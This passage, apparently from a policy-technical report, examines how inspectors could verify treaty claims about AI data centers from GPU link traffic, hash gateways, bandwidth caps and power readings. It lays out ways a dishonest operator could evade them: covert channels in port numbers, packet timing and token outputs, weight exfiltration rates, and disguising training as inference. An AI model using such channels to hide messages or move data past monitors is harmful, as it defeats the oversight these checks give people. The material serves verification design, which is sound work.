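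None of this would help if the operator never had the keys, which should be true of PCIe link keys under TDISP. NVIDIA has not published who holds the keys for NVLink encryption on Blackwell. If only the GPUs hold them, the operator could disclose only plaintext for NVLink, which carries most of the data, and the inspector could not check that plaintext against the ciphertext.

Even a genuine plaintext shows only what crossed a link. To connect it to a declared computation, the inspector has to repeat some of the work and compare the results. This is hard because GPUs round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated inference runs gave identical bits if the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exception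 was a kernel, used for some models with compressed weights, that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduced a full pass through a 4-billion-weight model on an ordinary processor, so an inspector might not need the operator's type of GPU. If these results hold for larger models, an inspector could treat a single wrong bit as evidence of a false declaration. The results cover only inference and don't show whether the same is possible for training.

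### Hashes at the outer wires

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places the tap at the edge of the data center, where there is little enough traffic to cover all of it. The aim is to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. All traffic passes through a gateway, which sends the inspector only hashes of the contents, while the operator keeps the originals. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the hash is the same. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

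The gateway also has to remove hidden messages that the hashes would not cover. For example, software normally chooses its own port number when it opens a connection, so it could send one secret bit by choosing port 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such header fields with random values. Each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither party controls the result. To prevent signaling through packet timing, the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

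Neither party has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fiber, so each party can copy what the other's equipment sends without being able to alter it. The operator can use its copy to check that only hashes reach the inspector. The same approach would be difficult inside a server, where PCIe and NVLink usually run over copper.

Most of the gateway exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Many of the components are already used elsewhere. Stock exchanges, for example, use taps based on reprogrammable chips, and these taps are available for links of 10 to 400 gigabits per second. But nobody has tested the complete design, and the researchers expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months. They estimate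 that storing a year of output from 100,000 GPUs serving users at full speed would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the data center's cost, even with very wasteful formatting.

The largest remaining leak is through the answers. Because a checker has to tolerate small rounding differences, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity and every output under the operator's control, that comes to 40 megabits per second. At that rate, the 129 GB of weights in the earlier 80-layer example could leave the building in about seven hours. Exact recomputation would remove most of this leak, so Cankaya's results on rounding matter for the gateway too.

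The preferred position for the gateway is just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming connections. A confidential service may have no such point, because users' connections would end inside the CVM so that the host can't read them. The gateway would then hash ciphertext, and the operator would have to store the session keys with its records and disclose the keys after the sessions ended. The operator would at least have these keys, because they are network keys chosen by software. Cankaya and colleagues note that freely chosen keys could carry hidden messages, and suggest generating the keys jointly, like the header values.

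The gateway's hashes commit the operator to one exact version of what was sent, but they don't show whether a server is training or serving users. Metadata monitoring, which records sizes and times, gives the inspector immediate but uncertain evidence without later help from the operator. Once the gateway has put packets on a fixed schedule, their timing reveals little about the computation, so an inspector who wanted both kinds of evidence would have to measure the traffic before it reached the gateway. The outer wires would be a poor place to detect training anyway, because a run can go on for weeks while sending almost nothing outside. Cankaya and colleagues propose further taps inside the data center to detect training but leave the details to later work.

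### Bandwidth limits between groups of GPUs

An inspector could also restrict a link instead of interpreting its traffic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and four include off-chip verification devices. Scher and Thiergart develop the most relevant version, in which groups of about 128 GPUs, called pods, could communicate at full speed internally but only very slowly with anything outside. A pod could still serve users, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not exchange gradients with other pods fast enough to take part in a large training run.

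Scher and Thiergart base their figures on Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive gradients at about 131 GB/s. Reading users' prompts would require only 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less. To account for methods of training over slow connections, they assume that pods could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which would still make training about 100 times slower. They present this limit as an illustration and describe the adjustment for new training methods as a large source of error.

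Pods could also train together by each handling some of the model's layers and passing activations along. Activations are smaller than gradients but still much larger than text. With Llama's dimensions, the activations and gradients for one token take up about 31,000 times as much space as the token's ID number. At the training speed Scher and Thiergart assume, this would require roughly 1.4 GB/s, more than 10,000 times the limit.

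Encryption hardly matters to this method, because the inspector would not have to read packets. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch between slow and fast settings, which the inspector could check with cameras and occasional visits. They also suggest metal enclosures around the pods to block hidden radio links, because even 5G phone speeds could be enough for training.

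The limit would be impractical without exceptions, since loading the model at one megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in 16 seconds, but an operator could also send out a full set of gradients in that time. An operator who exchanged gradients only during these full-speed periods would have to train for about 28,000 batches between exchanges. The experiments they cite used much smaller models and went up to 500 batches between exchanges. The larger of the two models already did worse at 500 than at 125.

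## Which signals hold up against a dishonest operator

A bandwidth limit works whatever the packets contain, because it caps how much data the link can carry. Measuring the traffic can give an inspector the same kind of assurance without slowing the link. If taps cover every path out of a server and record 20 gigabytes in a day, the server can't have sent out more than 20 gigabytes of data. Most other signals are weaker, because the operator's software decides how to divide the data, when to send it and how much filler to add.

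### What a total can rule out

Encrypted filler data looks the same as encrypted gradients. An operator can add filler up to the link's capacity, so an inspector can infer little about the work from high traffic. Reducing traffic is harder, because the GPUs still need the data that the work depends on.

Let V be the volume that trusted taps measure in a day on every path out of a server, and R the smallest volume that some kind of work requires. If V is less than R, the server did not do that work. Otherwise the inspector learns very little, since the traffic could be that work, other work or filler. For servers that train a model together by exchanging gradients,

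R = U × G / (*c* × *k*)

Here U is the number of weight updates per day, G is the amount of data a server sends in a full exchange, *c* is the factor by which the operator can compress that data, and *k* is the number of updates between exchanges. In ordinary training, *c* and *k* are both 1. Scher and Thiergart assume that each could reach 100, which would make R 10,000 times smaller. An inspector can measure V fairly precisely, so nearly all the uncertainty is in R, and better methods of training over slow connections would reduce R further.

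Scher and Thiergart still consider this kind of argument sturdier than most. An operator who claims that its chips spent their time on a declared job has to account for every operation, and it can easily leave gaps because software often repeats calculations to save memory. The claim that a group of chips could not have joined a larger training run does not depend on the declared jobs being complete or efficient.

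The exclusion fails if data can leave by a path without a tap, or if the operator could have divided the work so that it needed less communication. A server that trains a small model by itself doesn't need to send any data, so no reading could rule out such training.

The number, order and timing of packets can also carry a message, so a limit on bytes doesn't fully limit information. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a 100-gigabit link can send up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds, so the choice of how many to send could encode 19 bits. The order of the packets could encode much more, but even if every packet belonged to a different connection, it would add only about 18 bits per packet to the 1,600 bits the packet itself holds. An inspector who treats the whole payload as suspect could account for this extra capacity by adding a few percent to V.

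Power measurements show how much a trusted meter can still miss. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computation that a perfect power meter could fail to exclude, as a fraction β of the machine's capacity. The energy reading alone gives

β = *h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*r*₃ + ΔE/(*r*₃ × C)

The declared work uses a fraction *h* of the capacity C, and each of its operations takes between *r*₁ and *r*₂ of energy. A hidden operation takes at least *r*₃, and ΔE is the uncertainty about overhead such as cooling. The operator can run the declared work at close to *r*₁ per operation and use the energy saved for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves unused, which sets a second limit.

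On NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, β was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. Under the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work, β fell to 0.059. Both figures assume that the declared work really ran.

Traffic has an advantage over power here because a byte can never carry more than eight bits, whereas the energy used per operation varies widely. The weak step is inferring training from bytes, because plausible values of R span a factor of 10,000.

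### Sizes, timing, buffer patterns and addresses

Software in the CVM sets the size of each transfer, so the operator can enlarge, split or combine transfers. Adding filler increases overhead. According to Asad and Grunseid, encrypted PCIe copies have overhead for each byte and each call, and the overhead of NVLink encryption grows with the volume of data. Splitting a message adds a fixed delay for each piece but doesn't change the total number of bytes. An inspector can therefore use the size of a single transfer only as an upper limit on the data it carried.

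Some disguises would slow generation too much to be practical. In the 80-layer example, generation used 1 MiB messages and training used 128 MiB messages. If the operator padded every generation message to 128 MiB, the 160 all-reduces in each step would take about 0.16 seconds, and each user would get about six tokens per second. But training and prompt processing already use messages of the same size, so an inspector can't use message size to tell those two apart.

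The operator also controls timing, within limits. Software can delay any transfer and send filler at any time, but it can't send a result before computing it. Nobody seems to have measured how much disguising training on an encrypted GPU link would slow it down. The nearest evidence comes from power measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

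Their improved detector still caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four methods, including methods it had not seen before. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% once they added a special rule. They tested only one GPU, and they don't claim that their four methods are the best an adversary could find. Scher and Thiergart expect that slowing training by about 20%, which a state could tolerate, might be enough to defeat such classifiers.

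Bounce-buffer patterns are weaker still. The operator controls both the driver that fills the buffer and the host that observes it, and can easily change either. The pattern doesn't bound any property of the workload. If an inspector's tap counts the same half-megabyte chunks on the link, the count measures traffic volume and has the same strengths as any other total.

The addresses in packet headers have a similar weakness, since the host assigns them. Even a correct address may not identify the final destination. In confidential mode, PCIe data leaving a GPU goes to the processor, and the header doesn't show whether software there passes it on to a user, a disk or another GPU. The GPU's certificate is much harder to forge, but it identifies only the chip, not where its data goes.

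Identity matters mainly because it shows whether the taps cover everything. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a regulator must know how a cluster was configured and which devices it included to be sure that reported measurements are complete. An inspector who has traced the wiring, matched each certificate to a link and sealed the chassis can rely on V as long as the seals hold.

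### Three sources for the same number

An inspector could get a byte count from their own tap, from a report signed by the device, or from a counter that the operator's software reads. All three would include filler, so they differ in whether the operator can make the count too low.

The tap's record is the hardest to falsify because it doesn't pass through the operator's software, although the operator still chooses what crosses the link. Gargiulo and Kulp similarly argue that an operator who wants to falsify their probe's readings has to change the workload itself and accept a loss of speed. They acknowledge that the inspector would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. A tap also covers only the link it is attached to.

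A signed count could be nearly as good and would be especially valuable for NVLink, which is hard to tap. It would be reliable only if NVIDIA's firmware counted correctly and the operator, who can take the chip apart, did not extract the signing key. No documented NVIDIA report includes such a count.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) shows how useful ordinary counters can be when their readings haven't been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once per second, including power, temperature and PCIe traffic in each direction. A classifier using these readings recognized training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

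The results hold against the hardware's owner only if the owner can't switch off or alter the readings and can't feed false ones to the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari note that software alone can't guarantee either condition, and Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware needed for this do not yet exist. In confidential mode, the readings would also originate in the operator's CVM.

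### Padding, shaping and their price

An honest operator might also hide its traffic patterns, for privacy. Padding adds filler to a message to disguise its size. Shaping sends data on a schedule that does not depend on its content, and sends dummy messages when there is no data. Most research on padding and shaping is about website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper tries to recognize an encrypted web page from its packets. Liu and colleagues cite accuracies of 91% to 95% for undefended traffic from a fixed list of sites, and list the overhead of several defenses.

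| Defense | Method | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay | Accuracy of attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | Fixed packet size and rate, minimum duration | Over 100% | No figure | Lower, no figure |
| Tamaraw | Separate fixed rate for each direction, padding to blocks | 135% | 78% | Much lower, no figure |
| Walkie-Talkie | One direction at a time, sites made to look alike in pairs | About 31% | About 34% | No figure |
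| STAP | Asymmetric treatment of traffic | 18% | No figure | 48.3% |
| WTF-PAD and FRONT | Lighter obfuscation | Lower than the first two | No figure | Can exceed 90% |

The general pattern should also hold for GPU links. Defenses that add little traffic still leak a lot of information, and thorough ones use much more bandwidth. But the percentages probably don't carry over, because a web page loads in a few seconds on a mostly idle connection, while GPUs in training often have to wait for a transfer to finish. Filler that delays a gradient therefore also delays the computation. On a server's outer links, user traffic may leave so much spare capacity that doubling the traffic would have little effect on performance.

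An operator can also apply these defenses more easily than a web user can, because it controls both ends of every internal link. Its software can add filler at one end and discard it at the other without anyone else's cooperation.

GPU traffic is in other respects easier to analyze than web traffic. A web eavesdropper has to guess where one object ends and the next begins, but some data-center protocols put this information in readable headers. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an encrypted protocol that leaves message identifiers and positions readable so that the network can spread messages over several routes. PCIe headers expose comparable details, but it is not known whether encrypted NVLink does.

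Watching for longer also helps an observer average out random noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent disguise. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in identifying an application falls exponentially with the number of observations, provided the observations are independent. A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, but these steps are not independent, because an operator that has disguised one has probably disguised all of them in the same way.

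An inspector could instead compare the traffic with what the declared job should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) does this with power, checking five-second traces against the declared workload rather than against known examples of training. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that a server is running an approved job and record its normal measurements. Later deviations would prompt another look at the code. The inspector doesn't have to predict what disguised training looks like, but an operator might still hide other work behind traffic that matches the baseline.

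### "This server only serves users"

Suppose an operator declares that an eight-GPU server runs the 80-layer model with 64 billion weights, reading 900 million prompt tokens and generating 100 million tokens a day. With every layer split across the GPUs, each GPU should send about 4.6 petabytes a day over NVLink. Suppose the inspector's measurement matches this figure.

Training on 500 million tokens would produce the same volume of NVLink traffic. The operator could train on more tokens with that volume by running the GPUs as a pipeline, which needs about 280 times less NVLink traffic for the same work. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the server could train on at most 1.8 billion tokens a day, so the NVLink reading doesn't rule out any training that the GPUs are fast enough to do.

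At the same speed, this server would take about 400 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a former US reporting rule, by itself. To contribute to such a run, it has to exchange data with many other servers, which is why the outer links matter more.

The declared service needs very little outside traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token streamed to a user comes with about 200 bytes of packaging, so the generated text amounts to about 20 gigabytes a day. Even if taps on all outer paths confirm this figure, the inspector can't read the traffic and has to assume that all of it might be gradients.

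If ten servers trained the model together on batches of 3.2 million tokens, each would send 232 gigabytes per exchange. At the assumed speed they could complete about 5,600 updates a day:

| Method of training | Data each server must send per day | Compared with the 20 GB measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient exchange | 1,300,000 GB | 65,000 times as much |
| Compressed 100 times, exchanged every 100 updates | 130 GB | 6.5 times as much |
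| Compressed 100 times, exchanged every 650 updates | 20 GB | The same |

The measurement rules out the first two methods. The third goes slightly beyond the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, which used up to 500 updates between exchanges. Adding servers would make little difference if each still processed the same number of tokens between updates, because the volume per exchange would rise only to 258 gigabytes.

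Dividing the model's layers among servers would not avoid the limit either. A server in the middle of such a pipeline sends 16 KiB per token forward and another 16 KiB back, so without compression, 20 gigabytes would be enough for only about 600,000 tokens a day.

Incoming traffic may give an even tighter limit, since a server that exchanges gradients has to receive about as much as it sends. Prompts that arrive as plain text take roughly four bytes per token, or 3.6 gigabytes a day. That leaves room for one or two compressed gradient exchanges a day. A service that accepts images or video would need a much larger allowance, and this argument might then fail.

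The inspector could conclude that the server probably took no part in a large training run with other servers. It may still have done more than serve users, because these measurements don't rule out a smaller training job that stayed inside the server.

### "These GPUs do not exchange data"

A second operator declares that each of its eight GPUs serves users with a separate copy of the 8-billion-weight model. A high NVLink reading is useful here because it contradicts the declaration. An honest operator would have no reason to send filler between GPUs that don't communicate. The inspector would only have to allow for whatever small amount of traffic the links produce by themselves.

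A low NVLink reading isn't enough to confirm the declaration, because the GPUs can also exchange data through the CPU. Each GPU could send its 16 gigabytes of gradients over PCIe in a little over a second, and software in the CVM could sum them and return the result. So the inspector also needs a trusted tap on every GPU's PCIe link.

Suppose those taps record 5 gigabytes a day leaving each GPU. This is less than a third of one full gradient exchange, so ordinary training is impossible. But if the operator could compress gradients by a factor of 100, they could fit in 31 exchanges a day. At the speed assumed earlier, the GPUs could make about 4,500 updates a day on batches of 3.2 million tokens, so the exchanges would be about 145 updates apart. That interval is well within the range of the published experiments, so the inspector could not rule out this kind of training.

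An allowance of 1 gigabyte would push the exchanges more than 700 updates apart, farther than any of those experiments tested. It is unclear whether an honest server could stay within that allowance. If the service generated 100 million tokens a day, the chosen tokens would take up only about 50 megabytes per GPU. But the GPU's own requests and signals cross the same link, and no published measurement gives their daily total. An operator that swaps parts of the key-value cache to system memory could exceed the allowance quickly.

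An inspector can't verify the declaration that GPUs exchange nothing, because no measurement can rule out all exchange. Even on the tightly controlled outer links that Cankaya and colleagues propose, an operator could send about a thousand bits a day by choosing when to fake hardware failures. A treaty should therefore set a limit in bytes per day instead of banning all exchange.

### What metadata gives away

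Operators have legitimate reasons to resist detailed monitoring. Message counts and sizes can expose a model's structure, which companies often treat as a trade secret, and precise timing can expose the length of the answers users receive. Even daily totals reveal how much business the operator does.

Users' text may also be at risk. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a program to reconstruct text using only a mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts for each token. The program recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise reduced the accuracy but did not prevent the reconstruction.

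If the experts are on different GPUs, the choice of experts affects which GPUs exchange data. A tap on an NVLink would not normally reveal these choices directly, because each GPU holds many experts and each message combines tokens from many users. The risk of exposing the choices would be greater with a more precise tap or on a server with very few users at a time. An operator that pads this traffic may be protecting its customers, so padding alone should not count as evidence of cheating.

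Less detailed records reduce the exposure. Zhang and colleagues' suggested defenses against their NVLink attack include restricting access to counters and making clocks less precise. One reading per second would hide the number of layers in the 80-layer example. It might still reveal when the operator trains models, because Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy with only five seconds of such readings. However, they also used power and other signals, not just traffic.

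Daily totals would hide the training schedule too. They would still be almost as useful for detecting joint training, because the limit applies to the total data sent, regardless of when it was sent during the day. But the inspector would lose the message sizes and timing that might expose training inside a server, and could no longer compare short stretches of traffic with a declared job. It could also take a day to notice a violation, and the total would not help explain it.

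The tap could disclose even less by reporting, once a day, only whether the total stayed below the limit. The operator would need assurance that the tap sent nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues handle the same problem in their gateway by letting the operator copy the hashes and control their timing.

Shaping traffic on the outer links could help both the operator and the inspector. If the server sent data at a constant rate, with filler whenever users were quiet, the inspector would learn nothing from the pattern. The inspector could still use the total to rule out joint training, as long as the rate was low enough. In the first example, a constant rate three times the average would come to 60 gigabytes a day, less than half of the 130 gigabytes needed for heavily compressed training. This would not work on NVLink, because legitimate work there already needs petabytes.

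### Ratings for three treaty claims

The ratings below assume the operator is willing to lose some speed. "Evidence" means a signal can confirm or refute the claim within a stated limit, and a "hint" is a reason to look more closely.

| Signal | "This server only serves users" | "These GPUs do not exchange data" | "This server took no part in a large joint training run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of single transfers | Hint: odd sizes may contradict the declared model, but prompts and training look alike | Hint: gradient-sized transfers are suspicious, but small ones may be pieces of a large one | Hint: for the same reason |
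| Timing | Hint: exposes training that the operator has not disguised | No use: data can move at any time | Hint: simultaneous bursts on many servers suggest joint training |
| Bounce-buffer patterns seen from the host | No use: the operator runs the host and the driver | No use: same reason | No use: same reason |
| Addresses in packet headers | No use: they don't identify the work | No use: data may continue from the processor to another GPU | No use: the host assigns them |
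| Signed device identity | No use: it contains nothing about the work | Hint: shows which GPUs the taps must cover | Hint: for the same reason |
| High total, inspector's taps | No use: could be prompts, training or filler | Evidence against the claim on NVLink; only a hint on PCIe | Hint: needs an explanation, but may be user data or filler |
| Low total, inspector's taps on every path | Hint: excludes joint training, but not training inside the server | Evidence: limits the exchange, though never to zero | Evidence: if the total is too low for every known way of dividing the work |
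| Totals from the operator's software | No use: the operator can invent them | No use: same reason | No use: same reason |
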